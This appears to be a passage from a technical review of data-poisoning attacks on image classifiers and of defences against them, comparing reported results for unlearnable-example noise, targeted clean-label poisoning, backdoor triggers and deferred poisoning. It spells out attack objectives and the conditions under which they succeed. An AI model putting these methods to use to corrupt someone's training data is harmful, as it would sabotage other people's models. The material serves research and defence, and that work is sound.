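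The same applies to face recognition, where Huang and colleagues altered the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a collection. The resulting network identified those 50 people correctly in 16% of clean test photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. The alterations gave less protection when the network had to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. It still did well on the 50 people because it had learned to compare faces from thousands of other people's unaltered photographs.

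### The disagreement over error-maximising noise

Huang and colleagues reported that neither sample-wise random noise nor sample-wise error-maximising noise stopped a network from learning. They computed the error-maximising noise in 20 steps against a trained ResNet-18. Fowl and colleagues also used a trained ResNet-18 and the same limit on perturbation size, but took 250 steps. Networks trained on their altered photographs reached only 6.25% accuracy on clean ones, which is worse than guessing and worse than the accuracy after training with error-minimising noise.

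The number of steps explains part of the difference. Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 76.4% accuracy with perturbations from a simpler, single-step method, 16.5% with those from 50 steps, and 9.9% with those from 100. They did not test 20 steps, which would probably have given an accuracy between 76.4% and 16.5%. That would still be a substantial loss, so if both reports are accurate, other differences in the setup must have contributed.

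The disagreement could be due to chance. Error-maximising noise can push a photograph toward any wrong class, and Fowl and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends heavily on the random starting point. Their figures for this attack come from one of their better altered datasets. They also simulated crops and mirror images while computing the noise, but this is unlikely to explain the disagreement because a version without this step still reduced accuracy to 7.0%.

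A more stable version of the attack pushes all photographs of one class toward the same wrong class. It reduced accuracy to 7.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.6% to 1.5% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The version without chosen targets reduced ImageNet accuracy only to 36.6%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that without chosen targets, the perturbations push photographs toward a few wrong classes, so many true classes have similar noise, which is less useful for telling them apart.

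Sample-wise error-maximising noise is therefore at least as damaging as error-minimising noise when it is crafted with enough steps, and preferably with a chosen wrong class. Most of the direct evidence comes from Fowl and colleagues and from later papers with several of the same authors, but the effect is large and appears in five network designs.

The explanation also differs from that for error-minimising noise. Suppose an attacker perturbs photographs of dogs until a trained network calls them cats, but keeps the label "dog". The perturbation contains faint features that networks use to recognise cats. A new network trained on these photographs learns to associate these features with the label "dog", and later labels clean photographs of cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found this pattern of errors. The wrong association also explains accuracy below 10%, because it makes a network do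 worse than one that has learned nothing.

To check the explanation, they trained networks on the same perturbed photographs but changed each label to the class the original network now assigned. Accuracy on clean photographs rose from 6.25% to between 76% and 79%, depending on how they assigned the labels. In another experiment, they removed every photograph of a cat from the relabelled training set and trained a new network on the rest. It could still recognise clean photographs of cats, because it had trained on photographs of another class that had faint cat features and the label "cat".

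Before relabelling, the network classified 99.99% of its altered training photographs correctly but only 6.2% of the clean versions. Someone who measured only training accuracy would have thought the training had succeeded.

### Perturbations as shortcuts

Yu and colleagues looked for a property that different attacks share. They subtracted the clean photographs from the altered ones, gave each perturbation the label of its photograph, and fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone. They tested error-minimising noise, error-maximising noise with and without a chosen wrong class, and two attacks that approximate the search for the most damaging training set, DeepConfuse and Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks (NTGA).

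The linear classifier fitted 91.5% of the labels for error-maximising noise without a chosen class and 100% for each of the other four. Trained on the clean photographs, it fitted only 49.9%. The high fits are unlikely to have arisen by chance, because a linear classifier with 3,072 weights can usually separate only about 6,000 random points with arbitrary labels into two classes, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes.

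Yu and colleagues' result shows that sample-wise noise has an explicit correlation with the label even though no two photographs share a perturbation, contrary to what Huang and colleagues had written. Zhang and colleagues report that a linear classifier trained on the error-maximising noise of training photographs also works on the noise of test photographs.

Yu and colleagues concluded that the perturbations are shortcuts, then tried to build one without any model or photographs. For each class, their program placed a cluster of random points around a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, so that a linear classifier could tell the clusters apart. It turned each point into a faint mosaic of squares 8 pixels wide and added one mosaic to each photograph. This took less than three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise.

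A ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 13.5% accuracy, lower than with the error-minimising noise. The budgets differed slightly because Yu and colleagues limited the total length of each perturbation rather than the change in each value. Their limit was about 1.30, compared with 1.74 for a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255.

This experiment shows that a simple signal can poison a network without containing anything from the photographs. However, Yu and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that linear separability is sufficient for a successful attack. When they used the same procedure for making separable points but skipped the mosaic and let every pixel vary separately, accuracy stayed high if training included random crops and mirror images. They suggest that the mosaic works because neighbouring pixels vary together, as they do in photographs.

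Two results together give another reason to doubt that linear separability determines how much damage noise does. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that error-maximising noise is easier to separate linearly if it comes from an adversarially trained network than from an ordinary one. If it did determine the damage, noise from the adversarially trained network should be the stronger poison. But when Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs with that kind of noise, it still reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for noise from an ordinary network.

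Zhang and colleagues found that error-maximising noise was about equally separable whether it was made with 5, 10 or 100 steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues found that extra steps made it much more harmful. The two studies used different settings, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that the harm from error-maximising noise depends on the features it contains as well as on how easily a linear classifier can predict the label from it.

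### Noise that a linear classifier cannot separate

A perturbation can also do severe damage without being linearly separable. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) generates noise by computing each value from its neighbours, using a fixed rule that depends on the class. The starting values are random, so every photograph receives different noise.

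A one-dimensional version shows how a program can identify the class from the noise. Suppose the rule for cats makes each number the average of the previous two, and the rule for dogs makes it twice the previous number minus the one before that. Starting with 4 and 2, the cat rule gives 3, 2.5 and 2.75, while the dog rule gives 0, −2 and −4. To recognise cat noise, a program can subtract the average of the previous two numbers from each number, from the third onward. The result is always zero for cat noise, but the first result for this dog noise is 0 − 3 = −3.

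If the starting numbers were −4 and −2, all later numbers would change sign but the rule would stay the same. Positive and negative starting values are equally likely, so no position has a higher average in one class than in another. A linear classifier gives each position a fixed weight, so it can learn little from these perturbations. A convolutional network is well suited to finding the relation between neighbouring values, which indicates the class, because it applies the same small filter across the whole image. As with zero-mean grain added to the photographs of only one class, the average perturbation is zero but a model can still use the perturbations to predict the label.

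On photographs, the method computes each value from eight neighbours in a three-by-three pixel square, with separate rules for red, green and blue. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a small convolutional network by hand so that it identified the noise of every class perfectly.

In a 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' linear test on autoregressive noise. The classifier fitted 39.6% of the noise's labels, compared with 53.9% for clean photographs. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on photographs with this noise reached only 13.8% accuracy. An availability attack therefore does not need linearly separable noise. This supports a weaker form of the shortcut explanation, in which the noise still has to be a simple signal for the network that trains on it.

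How simple a pattern is to learn depends on the network. The ten random patterns of class-wise noise are always linearly separable if no two are the same. In the 2022 experiments, they reduced accuracy to 18.5% in ResNet-18 and 10.0% in DenseNet, but VGG-19 still reached 82.0% and EfficientNet 86.9%. The image content was apparently easier for those two networks to learn than the noise, or at least easy enough that they did not depend on it. Autoregressive noise had a more consistent effect, reducing accuracy to between 9% and 20% in seven network designs.

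### Comparing perturbations of equal length

Under the same limit on the change to each value, crafted noise that uses the full limit everywhere is about 1.7 times as long overall as uniform random noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed this difference in 2022 by scaling all perturbations to the same length. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random crops and mirror images, and it reached 93.6% accuracy when the training photographs were clean.

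| Perturbation | Accuracy at length 1 | Accuracy at length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, class-wise | 18.5% | 93.8% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 26.9% | 48.1% |
| Error-maximising, sample-wise | 16.8% | 25.0% |
| Autoregressive, sample-wise | 11.8% | 14.3% |

One table in the paper swaps the figures for error-minimising and error-maximising noise at length 1, but its text and other tables match the order given here.

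Halving the size of the random patterns made them harmless, although they still identified the class without error. The autoregressive noise was almost as effective at half its size. Noise linked to the label therefore poisons a network only if it is also strong enough for the network to learn it before, or instead of, the features in the photographs. The required strength differs greatly between kinds of noise. Fowl and colleagues likewise found that halving the maximum change per value to 4/255 raised accuracy from 6.25% to 40.1% for error-maximising noise that targeted no particular class.

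The number of classes and the size of the photographs also affect the results. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, ResNet-18 reached 73.9% accuracy when trained with class-wise random noise of length 1, compared with 75.3% when trained on clean data. On STL-10, whose photographs are larger, it reached 72.1% with the same kind of noise at length 3, compared with 83.7% on clean data. Autoregressive noise of the same lengths reduced accuracy to 4.2% on CIFAR-100 and 11.7% on STL-10.

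Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found that adding photographs with autoregressive noise to clean ones reduced accuracy, whereas adding photographs with error-minimising noise had slightly improved the network in Huang and colleagues' experiment. A network trained on only the clean 20% of CIFAR-10 reached 87.9%, but adding the other 80% with autoregressive noise reduced this to 83.3%. With only 5% clean photographs, adding the altered ones reduced accuracy from 75.0% to 62.7%, though the 62.7% figure varied by several points between runs.

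These differences are partly due to the training recipe. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' network was more accurate than Huang and colleagues' when trained on the clean 20% alone, so extra photographs had less room to improve it. Fowl and colleagues found an intermediate result for error-maximising noise. Adding the altered 90% to a clean 10% raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.3%, but adding an altered half to a clean half lowered it from 92.5% to 92.2%. In each study, a moderate share of clean photographs prevented the collapse that occurs when every photograph is altered. Adding the altered photographs to the clean ones then had an effect between a small gain and a loss of a few points.

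### What a poisoned network still learns

A network with low accuracy on clean photographs may still have useful features in its earlier layers but a last layer that relies on the noise. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by keeping the earlier layers of poisoned networks and training a new last layer on 5,000 clean photographs. They did this at each epoch and reported the highest accuracy. A network whose earlier layers still had their random starting weights reached 36.0% with a new last layer.

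| Noise in the training photographs | Linear classifier's fit to the noise | Accuracy after ordinary training | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 100% | 24.6% | 39.6% |
| Error-maximising, with a chosen wrong class | 100% | 8.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, class-wise | 100% | 10.0% | 66.8% |
| Yu and colleagues' mosaics | 100% | 25.8% | 43.3% |
| Autoregressive, sample-wise | 39.6% | 13.8% | 58.7% |

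The features learned with error-maximising noise were the most useful, and they improved throughout training. This fits Fowl and colleagues' explanation that such noise contains real features with the wrong labels, since a new last layer can match those features to the right labels. With autoregressive and class-wise random noise, useful features appeared only in the first few epochs and then deteriorated, which fits Huang and colleagues' experiment, where early stopping helped.

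Networks trained on data with error-minimising noise learned few useful features. When the noise was class-wise, training a new last layer on top of the poisoned network's earlier layers gave only 34.1% accuracy, less than training one on top of random layers. The claim that poisoned networks learn only shortcuts is therefore nearly right for error-minimising noise but wrong for several other kinds.

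The experiment is more useful as a diagnosis than as a way around the poison. Fowl and colleagues reached 82.3% accuracy by training a whole network on 5,000 clean photographs, a tenth of CIFAR-10. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the same number to train only the new last layer. Someone with that many clean photographs would therefore do better to train on them directly than to repair a poisoned network. But the result matters to data owners who want to keep a network from extracting any information from their photographs, because a network with low test accuracy may still have extracted some.

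### Adversarial examples that improve accuracy

Perturbations that raise the loss can also improve a network if the training program keeps recomputing them. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdvProp, which trains a network on clean photographs and on versions perturbed to maximise its error. The program recomputes the perturbations against the current network at each training step. AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, from 84.5% to 85.2% on clean ImageNet photographs, and also improved its accuracy on corrupted ones.

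Fowl and colleagues explain why fixed and recomputed perturbations have different effects. A network trained on one fixed altered version of a photograph only has to fit that version, and it can use the perturbation to do so. If the program recomputes the perturbation, each new one targets whatever the network currently relies on. To keep its loss low, the network then has to classify correctly throughout a region around each photograph, including the clean photograph.

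AdvProp differs from the poisoning experiments in other ways too. It trains the network on clean photographs at every step, which would limit the harm even if the perturbations were fixed. It also changes batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by their average and spread. AdvProp keeps one set of these statistics for clean photographs and another for perturbed ones, and the finished network uses only the clean set. Xie and colleagues found that mixing the photographs without separating the statistics gave lower accuracy, so recomputing the perturbations does not explain the whole gain.

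Recomputing the perturbations does not remove their link to the label either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network can therefore use the noise as a shortcut even during adversarial training, and that this may partly explain why such training usually lowers accuracy on clean photographs.

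## Experiments that target one prediction or plant a trigger

A trainer who tests a model on clean photographs will notice an availability attack, because accuracy collapses. A targeted attack can leave accuracy almost unchanged. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test photographs, so changing one prediction moves accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the sampling error of about 0.3 points. The targeted photograph may not be in the trainer's test set at all. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker alters a few training images so that the system passes one particular bag but otherwise works normally.

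Suppose the attacker wants a model to give the target photograph t a wrong label y′. The attacker looks for permitted perturbations δ that minimise

L(f_θ(δ)(t), y′)

where θ(δ) stands for the weights that result from training on the altered data. An exact solution would require tracing the effect of every altered pixel through the whole training run, which is impractical for deep networks. Researchers therefore use simpler objectives.

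### Matching the target's features

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used the features that a network computes just before its last layer. Write φ(x) for this list of numbers. If the target t is a fish and the attacker wants the network to call it a dog, the attacker starts from a photograph b of a dog and looks for an image x that minimises

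‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is small when x has nearly the same features as the fish. The second keeps x looking like the original dog, and β sets the balance between them. A person correctly labels the result "dog". To fit that label, training has to move the last layer's boundary so that these features fall on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up on that side too.

In their first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues kept all layers of a trained network fixed except the last, which they retrained on 1,800 ordinary photographs of dogs and fish and one altered photograph. They repeated this with each of 1,099 test photographs as the target, and the attack succeeded every time. Test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack also succeeded every time when they limited the change in each pixel value to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

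The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, a large change for such a small loss of accuracy. The feature space has 2,048 dimensions, so a boundary can turn in many directions without crossing other photographs. The last layer also had more weights than there were training examples, so it could fit the altered photograph along with all the others.

When Shafahi and colleagues let every layer of a trained network change, an attack with a single altered image failed. The earlier layers adjusted until the altered image's features were back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. With 50 altered images, 0.1% of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time for one pair of classes. But these images also contained a copy of the target at 30% opacity. That can change a pixel value by up to 76/255, so this result is little evidence about perturbations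 of 8/255.

### Matching the target's gradient

*MetaPoison* (2020) claims the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from random starting weights. Geiping and colleagues then found an objective for the same setting that takes much less computation. It uses the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each network weight.

Let g be the gradient of the ordinary training loss, and let g_t be the gradient of the loss for the target with the wrong label y′. A training step of size α changes the weights from θ to θ − αg. To first order, it changes the loss for the wrong label by

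−α g_t · g

If g and g_t point in similar directions, this change is negative, so ordinary training also makes the wrong label more likely. The attacker cannot add the target with a false label, but can look for perturbations whose combined gradient g_p points the same way. The objective is to minimise

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

which is 0 when the two gradients have the same direction, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite.

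Geiping and colleagues prove that training lowers the loss for the wrong label if the gradients are sufficiently aligned and the steps are small enough. The proof assumes alignment at nearly every training step, but the attacker computes it for only one set of weights. Their measurements suggest that the alignment persists as the weights change. In a network trained on altered data, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training, whereas in a network trained on clean data it turned negative after the first phase.

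On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the training photographs by at most 8/255 changed the target's prediction to the attacker's chosen label in 80% of trials with a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. All the altered photographs came from the class with that label. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.05% of the dataset is half of an average class.

On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the photographs altered by up to 16/255, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18. In the same set-up, MetaPoison succeeded in 42.5% of trials and the feature objective of Shafahi and colleagues in 1.25%.

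### How success depended on the test set-up

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four attacks under roughly their original test conditions, then changed one condition at a time. Two of the attacks, feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) and convex polytope, each have a single target. Zhu (2019) proposed convex polytope in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* for attacking unknown networks. It surrounds the target's features with those of several altered images. The other two are backdoors that use a small visible patch as the trigger at test time.

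| Test condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Common training method, with crops and mirror images | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Changes limited to 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Feature layers trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
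| Network design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Target photograph mirrored | 7% | 40% | – | – |

The original convex polytope test already used ResNet-18, and the original clean-label backdoor test already used a different network from the attacker's, so those two figures could not change. The paper's text gives 19% instead of 12% for convex polytope with crops and mirror images. Even so, at least one condition reduced each attack's success to 16% or less, and most of these conditions are ordinary in practice.

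Schwarzschild and colleagues also showed that the share of altered data is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. They kept that share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 photographs to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%.

They then proposed a standard test that alters 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, with perturbations limited to 8/255, and trained three network designs from random weights. Feature collision and convex polytope succeeded in about 1% of trials. Gradient matching succeeded in 26% on average, with 45% on ResNet-18 but only 8% on VGG-11, which the attacker had not used to compute the perturbations. Gradient matching is therefore a real threat, but it works much less reliably than the 90% figure suggests.

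An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching on 100 test photographs of aeroplanes and nine wrong labels, with eight trials for each pair of photograph and label. The average success rate was 79%. The attack succeeded in every trial for 59% of the pairs, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

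To predict which photographs are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and scored each photograph by how often it received its correct label over all epochs. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on photographs with low scores, but the rate fell to 47% for some wrong labels on those with high scores. Photographs near a decision boundary are thus easier targets, as one would expect if the attack works by moving the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues had similarly found that their attack succeeded on 70% of the aeroplanes that the network classified least confidently, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones. An attacker who can choose among several targets will therefore do better than the average, while one who needs a particular photograph misclassified may do much worse.

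### Backdoors with faint triggers

Keeping the training labels correct makes a backdoor harder to plant. If the attacker adds a trigger only to photographs of cats labelled "cat", a network can classify them by the cats' own features and may never come to depend on the trigger. Earlier attacks therefore changed the photographs to make those features less useful.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, studied small datasets that a trainer enlarges with synthetic images. Existing triggers were less effective on these images. The average success rate of COMBAT, one of the strongest earlier attacks, fell from 22.7% to 7.9%.

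Xiang and colleagues base their explanation on how confident a cleanly trained network is in the correct class after the attacker adds the trigger. If this confidence is low, the ordinary features no longer suffice, and a network trained on the images has to rely more on the trigger. On a subset of ImageNet, confidence was 0.33 for real photographs and 0.45 for synthetic ones, as the explanation predicts. On pet images, confidence was nearly the same for real and synthetic images (0.29 and 0.30), yet COMBAT's success rate still fell from 18% to 4%, so something else must also weaken triggers on synthetic images.

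The InvLBA attack places the trigger in the compressed representation that an image generator turns into a picture, rather than in the pixels. It finds a single change to this representation, shared by all the images, that makes a stand-in classifier h assign the finished image x′ to the attacker's class c. To do this, it minimises the loss L(h(x′), c) over the training images.

The attacker altered 20% of the images in one class, or about 2% of a dataset with ten equal classes. Across six datasets, the trigger made the model predict the attacker's chosen class an average of 72% of the time, ranging from 40% on a dataset of 196 kinds of car to 98% on a small version of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 0.1 points on average. Twenty people tried to pick out the one altered image from sets of five and were wrong 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% for guessing.

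A trigger designed to make one classifier choose class c might also fool a similar network trained only on clean images, in which case the altered training data would explain less of these success rates. The main results do not include a test on such a network. The perturbation limit is also hard to compare with 8/255, because Xiang and colleagues bounded the change in the generator's internal representation rather than in the pixels.

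### Deferred poisoning

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, designed perturbations that leave a model accurate on clean inputs but make it easier to fool later. The perturbations do this by increasing the curvature of the loss around each training photograph. If the loss rises by ½κh² when the input moves a distance h, where κ is the curvature, then moving the input by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 when κ is 10 and by 5 when κ is 1,000. The loss at the photograph itself is the same in both cases, so testing on clean photographs cannot reveal the difference.

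For a clean input x and its altered version x̂, the objective is to minimise

L(f(x), y) + L(f(x̂), y) − Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ²

where H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the altered input. The first two terms keep the model accurate on both versions, and the last rewards curvature. This is roughly the reverse of regularisation with noise, which penalises squared second derivatives of the model's output in the expansion by Rifai and colleagues.

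He and colleagues altered every training photograph by at most 3/255. On TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 reached 72% accuracy on clean test photographs with or without the attack. But the attack reduced the smallest change that fooled the model, as found by one standard search method, from 0.28% to 0.09% of the photograph's length as a vector.

The attack was easier to detect on the smaller photographs of CIFAR-10, where the accuracy of VGG-16 fell from 89% to 75%. A trainer who knew what accuracy to expect would notice the drop, but one without a clean copy of the data might not. Altering only 40% of the photographs limited the loss of accuracy to two percentage points and still reduced the smallest change needed to fool the network by 39%. When only 20% were altered, the effect was inconsistent, and the network became slightly or considerably harder to fool by two of the three measures.

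Random noise in test photographs also did more damage after the attack. Gaussian noise lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 89% to 80% after clean training, but from 75% to 45% after training on the altered photographs. A trainer who measures accuracy on corrupted photographs as well as clean ones could therefore detect this kind of harm. Better training might change the size of the effect, since He and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached only 81% on CIFAR-10 after clean training, compared with about 95% in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

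### Comparison with availability attacks

The table compares these attacks with error-minimising noise, the availability attack of Huang and colleagues. The figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

| Attack | Training data altered | Largest change per pixel value | What the attacker needs | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | A whole class or dataset | 8/255 | The labels and a stand-in network | Falls to about 20% on CIFAR-10 |
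| Feature collision with fixed features | 1 photograph in 1,801 | 2/255 | The target and the victim's feature layers | Falls by 0.2 points |
| Gradient matching | 0.05% to 1% | 8/255 to 16/255 | The target and, for reliable success, the network design | No noticeable change |
| InvLBA backdoor | 20% of one class | No pixel limit | Control over synthetic images and a stand-in network | Changes by less than 0.1 points |
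| Deferred poisoning | 40% to 100% | 3/255 | The whole dataset and a stand-in network | Falls by 0 to 14 points |

Unaltered photographs protect a network well against an availability attack. But a targeted attack has to change the prediction at only one point, and most of the unaltered photographs are too far from that point to prevent it. However, the attacker must also know the exact target and usually something about the victim's network. Deferred poisoning is closer to an availability attack in that it aims to weaken the network around every input.

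### Conditions the experiments leave untested

Most of these experiments assume the attacker has the exact image file the model will later classify. Schwarzschild and colleagues' results with mirrored targets suggest that success depends heavily on this. A new photograph of a real suitcase would differ in angle and light, which would probably change the image more than mirroring does. Xiang and colleagues did not test whether their trigger still works after being printed and photographed.

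It is also unclear how much of the training data an attacker could control. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked the first 100 Google Images results for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of them. An attacker who controlled a tenth of one ImageNet class would control 0.01% of the dataset, a fifth of the smallest share for which Geiping and colleagues report 80% success.

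There is little evidence from commercial systems. Geiping and colleagues uploaded an altered ImageNet dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. The intended wrong label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but was the top answer in only one. They tested a single target and allowed changes of up to 32/255, four times the usual budget.

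He and colleagues warn that fog, rain and changing light could mislead a driving system after deferred poisoning. Their experiments used computer-generated noise on small photographs, so the effect of real weather remains unknown.

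## Tests of whether noise and other defences undo poisoning

A trainer who suspects that someone has altered a dataset might add random noise to it, hoping to both mask the attacker's perturbations and regularise the model. For the simplest label-linked perturbations, a short calculation shows how strong the noise must be.

Suppose a poisoner adds a different random pattern to each class's photographs, moving every pixel value up or down by 8/255. Two such patterns differ in about half of a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 values, by 16/255 each, so the distance between them is √1,536 × 16/255 ≈ 2.46. A program given both patterns mistakes one for the other only if noise moves a photograph more than half this distance, or 1.23, toward the wrong one. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 typically moves a photograph by only 0.3 along any given line, far less than needed. Noise with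 a standard deviation of 0.5 moves it far enough only 0.7% of the time. Yet Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that both strengths lower accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs.

The variation between photographs does not hide the patterns either. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, used ten such patterns as the weights of a linear classifier, which correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 altered photographs. A network has to discover the patterns first, so in practice weaker noise might be enough to hide them. But 5,000 photographs share each pattern, and averaging over them makes independent noise about 70 times smaller.

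In a related test, Zhu and colleagues either added 0.5 to every pixel value in the training photographs or subtracted 0.5 from every value. This shift is about 16 times the attacker's budget. Networks trained on shifted clean photographs recognised fewer than half of the unshifted ones. Networks trained on shifted poisoned photographs recognised at least 90% of unshifted photographs with the same poison, for each of five kinds of poison, so they could still use the poison when the shift had ruined much of the picture. This evidence is indirect because a constant shift is probably easier to ignore than random noise.

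Ordinary augmentation also protects poorly against poisoning. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained their networks with random crops and mirror images, but accuracy still collapsed. Huang and colleagues augmented data that contained error-minimising noise and reached an accuracy of 58.5% at best.

### Augmentation, compression and purification

*Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares defences on CIFAR-10 against eight availability attacks, including error-minimising, error-maximising and autoregressive noise. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test photographs. The middle column of figures shows how much each defence lowers accuracy when the training data is not poisoned.

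| Defence | What it does | Clean training data | Altered training data, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.6% | 15.7% |
| Greyscale | Removes colour | 92.7% | 38.3% |
| Bit-depth reduction | Allows fewer brightness levels | 89.0% | 52.8% |
| Linear projection | Removes learned linear patterns, with strong augmentation | 86.8% | 63.2% |
| Adversarial augmentation | Chooses image changes that are hard for the model | 92.3% | 65.1% |
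| Adversarial training | Trains on worst-case changes of up to 8/255 | 85.2% | 74.7% |
| JPEG | Discards fine detail | 85.5% | 82.6% |
| AVATAR | Adds noise, then removes it with an image generator | 89.6% | 84.7% |
| D-VAE | Compresses and reconstructs each photograph | 93.3% | 90.0% |

None of these defences is plain random noise. D-VAE is the method that the paper proposes, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

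Strong augmentation works better against some attacks than others. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that Borgnia and colleagues weakened backdoors with mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another. Huang and colleagues had found that error-minimising noise survives both. One likely reason is that if every photograph has noise linked to its label, blending two photographs mixes their noise in the same proportions as their labels, so the noise still predicts the label.

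Zhu and colleagues augmented the photographs with random zooms, mirror images, colour shifts and conversion to grey. This raised accuracy from 10.1% to 75.6% for error-minimising noise and from 7.2% to 57.0% for error-maximising noise. They then added a second step, perturbing each photograph to mislead a small, adversarially trained two-layer network. This step gave only 10.7% accuracy by itself against error-minimising noise, but 88.0% when combined with the augmentation. The combination reached only 61.2% against error-maximising noise.

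Compression removes some perturbations along with useful detail. Greyscale conversion removes a perturbation only if its changes to red, green and blue roughly cancel, which explains why it lowers accuracy only slightly and fails so often. JPEG is far more reliable, but it lowers accuracy on clean data by nine percentage points. In 2023, Liu, Zhao and Larson combined greyscale, bit-depth reduction and JPEG as Image Shortcut Squeezing. No single operation works well against every attack, so a trainer who does not know the attack may choose the wrong one.

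AVATAR comes closest to using random noise successfully. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe it as adding Gaussian noise to each altered photograph, then removing the noise with a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to turn noise back into pictures. The noise covers the perturbation, and the generator fills in the detail that the noise destroyed. In the 2024 comparison, however, the generator had been trained on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, and someone who has those does not need the poisoned ones.

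D-VAE needs no clean photographs. It is based on a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes each photograph as a short list of noisy numbers, which can carry only limited information, and reconstructs the photograph from them. Yu and colleagues argue that this limit suppresses poison in particular. Suppose a feature's two class averages each lie r standard deviations from the midpoint between them. The information needed to keep the feature is between ½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ ln(1 + r²). The two ordinary features in the earlier two-feature example have r = 1 and each need at most 0.35. The shortcut added to that example has r = 10 and needs at least 1.6, so a tight limit damages it first.

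The method first reconstructs each photograph under a tight limit, which leaves most of the perturbation out of the reconstruction. A second decoder, given the class label, learns to predict the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction, and the method subtracts this prediction from the photograph. It repeats the procedure with a looser limit and finally uses a reconstruction as the purified picture. Average accuracy was 80.5% without the first round and 40.1% without the final reconstruction.

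On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the purifier D-VAE raised average accuracy over four attacks from 4.7% to 75.0%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with D-VAE still averaged 87.6% when the attacks used larger perturbations, such as 16/255. The attackers had not designed their perturbations to survive D-VAE, though. The method can also help an attacker. Yu and colleagues used D-VAE to extract the perturbations from error-minimising data, then added them to clean photographs. A network trained on the result classified only 9.6% of clean test photographs correctly.

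### Adversarial training and its budget

Adversarial training has the clearest theoretical justification, which is Tao and colleagues' upper bound on clean loss, described earlier. The bound holds for any data and any distance measure if the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's, but a much larger budget may make the bound too loose to be useful. The bound also gives no protection unless training can make the worst-case loss on the altered data small.

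Adversarial training often recovered much of the lost accuracy even with a smaller budget than the attacker's. Zhu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with error-minimising noise of up to 8/255, without augmentation. Accuracy stayed at 10% for defence budgets up to 2/255, but rose to 19% at 3/255 and 70% at 4/255. It peaked at 77% at 6/255 and fell to 62% at 16/255, because adversarial training itself lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Huang and colleagues had earlier reached 79% with adversarial training.

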